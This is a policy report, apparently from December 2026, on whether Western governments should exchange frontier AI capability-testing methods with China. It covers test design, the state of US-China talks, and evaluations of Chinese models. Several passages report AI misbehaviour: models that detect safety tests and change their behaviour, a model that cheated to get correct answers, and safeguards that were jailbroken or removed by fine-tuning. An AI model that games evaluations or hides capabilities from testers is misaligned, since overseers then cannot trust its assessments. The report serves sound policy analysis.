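# Whether engaging China on frontier AI capability assessment serves Western security interests

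## What would be exchanged, between whom, and where the talks stand

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as assisting a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. Developers of advanced models run these tests before they release a new system, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that run their own. The United States and Britain share part of this work with each other. China, home to the closest competitors of the leading American laboratories, is not part of that arrangement, and Western specialists disagree about whether to include it.

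The disagreement became practical on 10 November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected Washington and Beijing to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase could cover both a two-page checklist and the software a government laboratory uses to measure how well a model attacks a network. Sharing the checklist would carry almost no risk, but sharing the software might help a rival build a better hacking tool. Judging a concrete proposal therefore requires knowing what a test consists of, which parts of it would be exchanged and who would receive them.

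### From threat scenario to threshold

Testers begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might do harm, with what skills and by what steps. In one invented example, a small criminal group with no expert hacker wants to shut down a water utility. The group would have to get into the utility's office network, obtain an administrator's password, move from machine to machine and reach the computer that controls the pumps. The worry is that a model could supply the skill the group lacks.

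The testers derive test items from the scenario. Some are written questions with known answers. Others are automated test environments, each consisting of a simulated task and a program that scores the model's actions. For this scenario, the environment might be a dozen virtual machines laid out like the utility's network, with a secret string of characters on the pump controller that only a successful intruder could read. The program records a success if the model returns the string. Such an environment can run thousands of times without a human judge, and a developer can use it to train a model as well as to test one.

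A model given only a plain instruction often does badly, because it may refuse, lose track of the task or lack the tools it needs. Testers therefore work on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out the most a model can do. They might give the model a command line and a place to keep notes, let it retry after a failure, or use a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. A determined attacker would do much the same, so the result of a test with poor elicitation depends more on the tester's effort than on how dangerous the model is.

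The last two elements are the score and the threshold, the level at which a developer or government has decided that a response is required, such as extra safeguards or a delay. Suppose the threshold is reaching the pump controller in 20% of attempts. With a plain instruction, the model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts, or 4%, and the developer releases it. After a few weeks' work on tools and prompts, the same model succeeds in 14 of 50, or 28%, and the developer has to hold it back. But with only 50 attempts, an observed 28% is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 42% (a 95% confidence interval), so the true rate could still be below the threshold.

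These figures are made up. In a real exchange, a foreign government that received only the number "4%" would learn very little unless it also knew how hard the testers tried, how often they ran the test and which version of the model they tested.

Biology is harder still because testers cannot let a model carry out an attack. They use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting or trials in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without the model's help. Experts must then set the threshold by judging how much help is too much, and experts from two countries may well disagree.

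### Six things that could change hands

Proposals for "cooperation on testing" tend to group together exchanges that reveal very different information. Separating them into six kinds makes it easier to compare what a counterpart would receive from each in the water-utility case.

| Kind of exchange | What the counterpart receives |
|---|---|
| Risk categories and thresholds | The view that a break-in at a utility without expert help is a severe risk, and the 20% line |
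| Testing and reporting procedures | Rules on when the test takes place, how many attempts it needs, who signs the report and which office gets it |
| Results on named models | The finding that a particular model reached the controller in 14 of 50 attempts |
| Test items and automated test environments | The simulated network and its scoring program |
| Elicitation methods | The prompts, tools and training that raised the result from 4% to 28% |
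| Access to unreleased models | A connection to the model, or a copy of it, weeks before the public has it |

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that the two governments borrow the three risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Xiao is deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and does not speak for the government. The article also names "predeployment testing expectations", incident reporting and responsible release practices, all of which are procedures, as areas where the two sides could converge. Bessent's "best practices" most naturally means procedures too, though the wording could also cover test items or elicitation.

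Governments can sometimes get results on named models without an exchange. In September 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its own measurements of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need China's consent, because DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. CAISI cannot use this method to test models that Chinese companies have not yet released.

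Some test material is also public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has made its general software for running tests freely available since 2024 but keeps sensitive test items private. METR, an American non-profit that tests models, has published general guidance on elicitation, but the methods that work best on a given model usually belong to the company that built it. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. That remains the most intimate form of exchange, and it took place between close allies with the companies' agreement.

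In the rest of this report, "engagement" means an exchange on capability assessment between Western and Chinese bodies that at least one government conducts or approves. The term can refer to any row of the table, so a minister who "supports engagement" without specifying which kind has said almost nothing about risk.

The rows are also hard to keep separate in practice. Suppose two governments agree only to compare results on one published model, and one gets 4% while the other gets 28%. To find out why, they have to compare the number of attempts, then the test items, and finally the elicitation methods. Wanting comparable results pushes governments to reveal more, so a negotiator who wants to share nothing beyond procedures has to set that limit beforehand.

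### The bodies on each side

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers and has no power to license or forbid a model. In June 2026, as Xiao notes, the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, both of which stress evaluations of frontier models.

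UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too began in 2023 as a "safety" institute, and it changed "safety" to "security" in its name in February 2025. It also depends on developers' consent for early access to their models. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, wherever the companies are based. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

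These bodies meet in an international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. China had not joined by then. It has launched its own organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xiao writes that some in Washington see as a rival institution.

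China has no single counterpart to CAISI or UK AISI, and authority is divided among ministries and agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews generative AI services before public release, mainly for forbidden content. The industry and science ministries set standards and fund research. The foreign ministry conducted the first official talks on AI, and the commerce ministry has spoken for China on the 2026 talks.

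Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with government backing, published a framework for frontier risks in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tested a range of models against it. The framework uses "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for outcomes it defines as intolerable, which makes it a natural starting point for talks about thresholds. But the laboratory also develops its own models, so a Western body that gives it a test environment is giving that environment to a developer.

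The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, presents itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart of the foreign institutes. It is a coalition rather than an agency, and it mainly represents its members, which include Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, in international discussions. An agreement with the association would reach many of China's best safety researchers but would not bind any ministry or company.

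The companies are the remaining party, and in some ways the decisive one, because they choose what to test before release. The best known include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Xiao reports that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have both recently spoken publicly about safety evaluation.

Companies, universities and specialised research groups hold most of the knowledge, while governments hold the power to make agreements, a mismatch Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". The official channel of 2026 widens it. A report in a Chinese business daily, 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), names the two leads as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations. Neither has a testing laboratory. On the American side, CAISI answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions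 should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, but played those differences down on 20 November. A proposal for testing needs to name the body on each side that will do the work.

Unofficial contacts partly fill the gap. Experts from the two countries meet without a government mandate in Track II dialogues, and officials join them in Track 1.5 talks. Several series of these meetings already cover misuse and evaluation. They count as engagement in this report only where a government conducts or approves the exchange.

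### The official record, from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks followed. In May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao calls the decision significant but notes that Beijing had not set out a public agenda by September. As a result, many of the proposed topics came from the American side.

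The plan became more specific during preparations for Xi's return visit. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the United States was open to discussing shared risks in talks that weekend. The talks produced a proposal for an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). By that count, the Geneva talks belong to a separate series, and "the next round" means the second round under this mechanism.

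Trump and Xi endorsed the result in Washington at the end of that week. The two governments' accounts agree on substance. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet, as summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), lists the same two items, but with "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and a next meeting "by November". Neither Xinhua's text nor Berkowitz's summary mentions the testing of models. The incident channel is not an exchange on assessment either, because governments would use it to notify each other of serious AI incidents after they happen. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded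 that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent first publicly raised testing before release in his speech of 10 November. He presented it as an expectation for the dialogue, alongside "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him room to approve such discussions, but that a treaty modelled on arms control remains very unlikely.

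The two presidents met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The AI result that became public concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. VOA, the American state broadcaster, points out that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. In the vaguer Chinese account, from Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

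Trump said that both leaders want regulation, according to Fox News, as cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Neither remark is a reliable guide to what American negotiators may offer. The reports from Shenzhen do not mention testing methods.

聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report written before the November round of the dialogue, gives its date as 27 November and says both teams were still settling the agenda and the participants, in person and online. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, also described the session as upcoming on 24 November. It argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. No public account of a meeting on the 27th had come to light by early December, so it is unknown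 whether the round took place or what was discussed.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) discusses the meeting in the context of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 and a dispute over rare earths, but mentions no plan for AI testing. Relations have meanwhile worsened. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry condemned American limits on computing power and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups.

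The public record shows that the two governments officially agreed in September to a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, and that they reached an oral understanding on military use in November. For the six rows of the table, the record contains an American expectation but no announced exchange.

### What counts as a gain, and for whom

An exchange serves Western security if it leads to fewer or less severe harms to Western people, infrastructure and armed forces than would occur without it. Better relations with Beijing count only to the extent that they reduce those harms. Even without an exchange, Western testers can examine any open-weight Chinese model and read what Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes, and they meet Chinese colleagues in Track II dialogues. Chinese testers can already read a great deal of Western work. An exchange should therefore be judged only by the benefits it adds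 to this existing access and the harm from anything China would not have learned otherwise.

If a testing procedure is harmless enough to give to Beijing, a Western government could publish it instead, which would also make it available to developers in every other country. The case for talks therefore has to rest on something publication can't provide: answers to questions about how to apply the procedure, a Chinese procedure in return, or a commitment to use one.

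Western countries' interests also differ in some ways. The United States is home to most of the leading laboratories and would lose the most if an exchange helped Chinese developers catch up. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. By that reasoning, an exchange that narrowed the lead would have to improve safety enough to make up for the lost protection.

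Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States, but its testing institute, UK AISI, relies on American companies for early access to their models. If those companies came to suspect that their test results, or the methods behind them, might reach Beijing, they could end that access. Britain would then have given up a good view of the most capable models for a partial view of Chinese ones.

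The European Union already has legal authority over Chinese developers who sell in its market, so it may need a voluntary exchange less. It also has a strong interest in preventing a deal between Washington and Beijing from weakening its own rules. The United States and the EU have coordinated little. Their dialogue on China met in Brussels at the start of December for the first time since September 2024, according to Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*.

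These differences could affect the details of a test. Xiao proposes that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure. If developers on both sides then built their cyber tests around American and Chinese power grids, a model might pass all of them and still be dangerous to infrastructure elsewhere, such as the port of Antwerp.

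## Whether shared methods would make Chinese models safer

Supporters of an exchange usually begin by noting that only some harms from AI cross borders. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen, the damage is local. A model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack endangers people everywhere, as Castro argued in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025).

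Chinese developers often publish their models, which adds to the exposure. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishing a model, unlike keeping it closed, cannot be reversed. The developer also can no longer see who uses the model or for what. Once one professional team removes the safeguards and posts the altered model, attackers without that skill can use it too.

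A Western hospital network's security therefore depends partly on the least careful of the developers whose models are good enough to attack it, and more caution at Anthropic or OpenAI does not change that. The proposed remedy is a safety floor, a minimum of testing and safeguards that all leading developers meet, wherever they are. Its value depends largely on every one of them meeting it. If six Chinese developers hold back a dangerous model and the seventh publishes one just as capable, attackers will download the seventh developer's model, and the other six will at most have given defenders more time to prepare.

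Sharing test methods makes a Chinese model safer only if three steps succeed. The developer must first adopt a method it would otherwise lack. The method must then reveal a danger that the developer's own tests would have missed. Finally, the developer or the Chinese state must respond by changing the model or its release. Suppose the chances of these steps are 40%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the previous step succeeded. The chance that sharing makes a given model safer is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any others. Even an excellent method brings no gain if the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the tests found.

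### What Chinese testers already have

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for most of the dangers that worry Western governments. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reported results in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion. The researchers sorted the models into green, yellow and red risk zones. No model reached the red zone. Some reasoning models entered the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, but all models stayed in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), the laboratory tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

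The laboratory's next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), appeared in February with more complex cyber scenarios and trials of countermeasures. It covers five areas, which no longer include biological and chemical risks.

Other state-backed testers have moved in the same direction. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, in its May 2025 benchmark update, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. By February 2026 CAICT had added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. That same month, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presented a separate suite of frontier-risk tests from the Beijing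 Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Among the companies, Z.ai has published unusually detailed cyber results. Its model card for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model announced in August 2026, describes the design of three cyber tests and compares the model with its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

| Test | What the model must do | Design | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
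| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 1,507 tasks, one run each, no time limit | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym | Develop working attacks | 869 tasks, one run each, six-hour limit | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards a working attack | 41 tasks, at most 300 rounds of interaction | 24.4% | 54.4% |

Z.ai ran these tests itself, and nobody had independently verified the scores when The Standard published *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The company also worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). With these partners and benchmarks, Z.ai has little need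 for a foreign government to introduce it to cyber testing.

A shared method is more likely to be new in China if it covers biology than if it covers cyber. The GLM-5.3 card lists 16 benchmarks, and none of them measures help with biological or chemical weapons. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapon requests less reliably than American models did. Trials with human participants also need a secure laboratory, unlike written tests. Chinese developers may run such trials without publishing them, since discretion is sensible in this field.

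### What a better test would find

The scores in the table show why careful test design matters. GLM-5.3 scored about 7 percentage points higher than its predecessor on CyberGym, but completed more than three times as many tasks on ExploitGym. A developer that ran only CyberGym would have seen a modest improvement in finding flaws and missed a large one in turning them into attacks.

The notes to the model card also show how much testing depends on practical skill. Z.ai deleted the version history from the test software so that the model could not look up the answer, and restricted the model's internet access to a short list of sites. In two coding tests, Z.ai replaced automatic checks against cheating because they had rejected honest solutions. Readers of a benchmark's paper could easily miss such problems until they ran into them. This is the best reason to think that testers can learn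 things from talking to each other that they can't learn from publications, though Z.ai solved these problems alone.

Open-weight models need further tests because an attacker can retrain them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release, through malicious fine-tuning and editing the weights, to learn what a well-resourced opponent could extract. Ordinary tests show only the minimum such an opponent could achieve. Retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the most advanced techniques for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

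Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests. Anthropic later got past these safeguards with relatively simple techniques, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). But Z.ai had already acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company therefore already knew that the safeguards could be removed, though a more thorough test could have shown how little effort that takes.

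Chinese testers have produced other unwelcome findings without foreign help. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Chinese models change their behaviour when they detect one, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Tse and colleagues describe the same problem in frontier models generally. Western institutes have no complete solution to share, so working with China on this would mean joint research with an uncertain result, and the Chinese side might contribute as much as it received.

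### From a finding to a changed release

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer changing a release on safety grounds. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

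Z.ai then published the weights. By early December, the model's page on the sharing platform Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads over the previous month. The test had changed the release date and the preparation for it, and had given the partners a head start on finding flaws, but attackers still got the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register for access to their models with the strongest hacking skills.

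Z.ai may also have had a commercial motive. It marketed GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos, the Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations, and a public warning about a product's power is good advertising. The precaution may still have been sincere, but a single two-week delay that did the company little harm doesn't show whether it would accept a long one.

In November, Tse and colleagues from Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for how developers should release models. A model in the green zone can be fully released immediately, one in the yellow zone calls for a staged or restricted release, and one in the red zone calls for suspension. They want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's owner can still monitor users and cut them off. They cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but this isn't an independent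 assessment, since Z.ai staff contributed to the framework. They leave the extra margin for open-weight models to "holistic judgment", so outsiders have no score at which a company would have to stop.

When a developer tests a model limits what it can do about a bad result. Tse and colleagues regard filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, since nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but filtering has to happen before the main training run. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and obtained all its gains from later training, so a test of the finished model came too late for filtering unless the company retrained the base model. A shared rule about when to test could therefore do more for safety than a better test for the last two weeks before release.

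### What the Chinese state requires

China already requires developers to register and test models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a flexible system that combines these requirements with technical standards written jointly by experts from industry, academia and government. It notes that the early rules aimed to control how AI creates and spreads information. Much of that focus remains. A July 2026 study described in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Party's narrative as a security risk. A model could therefore pass the mandatory tests without being tested for its ability to break into a network.

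Chinese authorities have paid more attention to catastrophic misuse, mostly by issuing guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. The framework covers the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, and a third version followed in September 2026. CAICT's testing relies on companies volunteering, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register for the 2026 round.

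One newer rule does apply before a product exists. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Whether a committee asks for a test of weapons-related capability will depend on its members and the standard they apply. An agreed list of severe risks could help provide that standard.

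So far, the Chinese authorities have allowed developers to publish the strongest models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials in Beijing considered the risk tolerable for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This may be changing. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which basic models would remain free to publish, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. New export controls on AI followed in the autumn, although Concordia AI judged them "not the end of open weight".

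A security review of that kind could supply the missing power to act. It would reduce Western exposure whatever Beijing's reason for introducing it, and Beijing is moving towards it without any exchange of test methods. The case for Western involvement is that the reviewers will have to decide what to test, and without Western input they may focus on political content or on keeping valuable technology in China.

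### Missing know-how or missing incentive

All this supports the main objection, that Chinese developers already have the methods but lack a reason to hold models back. They use the same cyber benchmarks as their American competitors. They can also read the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five companies that Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits with fuller versions. Chinese companies also made international safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of these companies had fulfilled them. Compliance among signatories elsewhere was also patchy.

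China has strong incentives to publish open models. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and earn goodwill, and Cheung and Wang argue that they also help China offset its shortage of computing power. Sharing a test procedure would not change these benefits.

The reply is that good intentions and public papers are not enough to produce a competent test. Sheehan observes that frontier safety research is long established in the United States and newer in China. Knight and Singer think that China lacks the American infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, which they describe as including independent evaluators, company teams and government bodies. The gap is closing. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that China's monthly output of frontier-safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. That growth suggests that China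 has people who could use advice, and that they will need less of it each year.

The know-how reply is convincing for adoption and, in biology, for discovery, but it does not apply to the decision to delay or withhold a model. The best argument that an exchange could affect that decision comes from a Lawfare article, which predicts that Chinese regulators will eventually restrain very capable releases because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party. The article argues that Washington has an opening to shape the regulation before it is settled. On this view, the exchange would influence what the rules require, while the incentive to regulate would come from within China.

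Knight and Singer offer a precedent from gene editing. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first hailed the work, then punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought its ethics rules closer to foreign ones, "at least on paper". The scandal gave the government a reason to act, and it could borrow from existing foreign standards. For AI, the precedent supports having procedures ready to adopt after an accident. That is a real benefit, but it would come later than advocates usually promise.

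### What the advocates would share

Knight and Singer propose that the two sides discuss how to run tests while keeping the tests' content secret. The two sides would compare how they organise red teams (groups that try to make a model misbehave), how they use other models to replace scarce human experts, and how they test models that can write code or browse the internet on their own. For biology, they would discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes. The discussions would exclude the specific tactics that make a model misbehave and the biological knowledge that would make its help dangerous. Of the six kinds of exchange, the proposal therefore supports testing and reporting procedures and a shared list of the gravest risks, but rules out elicitation methods and sensitive test items.

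Castro goes further, proposing that researchers compare data on failures, benchmark their evaluation tools and hold joint red-team exercises under strict protection of intellectual property. This would involve sharing results and test items, and people who red-team a model together will see one another's elicitation methods. He says none of this requires trust, which is more plausible for the incident reports he also recommends than for the joint exercises.

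Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, was more cautious. He wanted Britain to pursue emergency preparedness, a framework for stopping work on models that reach certain levels of risk, and independent research on verifying developers' tests. He wrote that Britain should examine technical exchanges carefully because they might improve Chinese AI. His case supports common thresholds and procedures, but not the other four kinds of exchange.

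In borderline cases, Sheehan says, the West should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The percentages are illustrative, and negotiators would rarely have actual measurements. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead, and he would walk away if China only wanted to trade safety for chips.

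The advocates' caution would limit what talks about safeguards could do for open-weight models. Knight and Singer consider it safe to discuss content filters, usage restrictions and other tools outside the model, and would rule out discussing anything that requires access to its inner workings. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the outside tools. The safeguards that might still work after the model's release, such as filtered training data and tamper-resistant training, are part of how a developer builds it. Researchers have published work on both, so a Western government could point Chinese developers to it without holding talks.

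Procedures for biological trials are a better subject for talks. Chinese developers have published little about them, and experts can discuss their design without naming a pathogen. The developer would still have to wait for the results. A trial with human participants takes much longer than a set of written questions, and Z.ai's delay was two weeks.

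## Whether an exchange would give earlier warning

Even if an exchange made no Chinese model safer, it could still help Western governments learn of dangers sooner, in three ways. An incident notice is a report that something is going wrong now, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) leaving its test environment and entering a foreign network. A capability warning is a report that a model can do something dangerous, ideally sent before anyone outside the company can use the model. General insight is a better understanding of what Chinese developers are building and how they handle the risks. Each is worth having only if it improves on what Western governments already find out on their own, which was a good deal in 2026.

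### What Western testers find out alone

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, averaged 11.

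The second test was ExploitBench, which Z.ai later ran on GLM-5.3. Each of the benchmark's 41 tasks starts from a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It was never able to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes noted that their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a small selection of tests.

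Published weights allow a fuller examination. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and reported 22 days after the release. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI reported on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

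Companies test these models too. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding, but anyone with the hardware can download the weights and check the result.

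Testers often summarise such results as a lag in months. CAISI first combines many tests into one ability score, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. The lag is the time since an American model reached the same score.

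Estimates of the lag differ between testers. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 covers all the fields it tested (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tests (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The American government (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*) and the research organisation Epoch AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) have each estimated the lag for GLM-5.3.

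| Chinese model | Tester | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General capability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 70 narrow cyber tests | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

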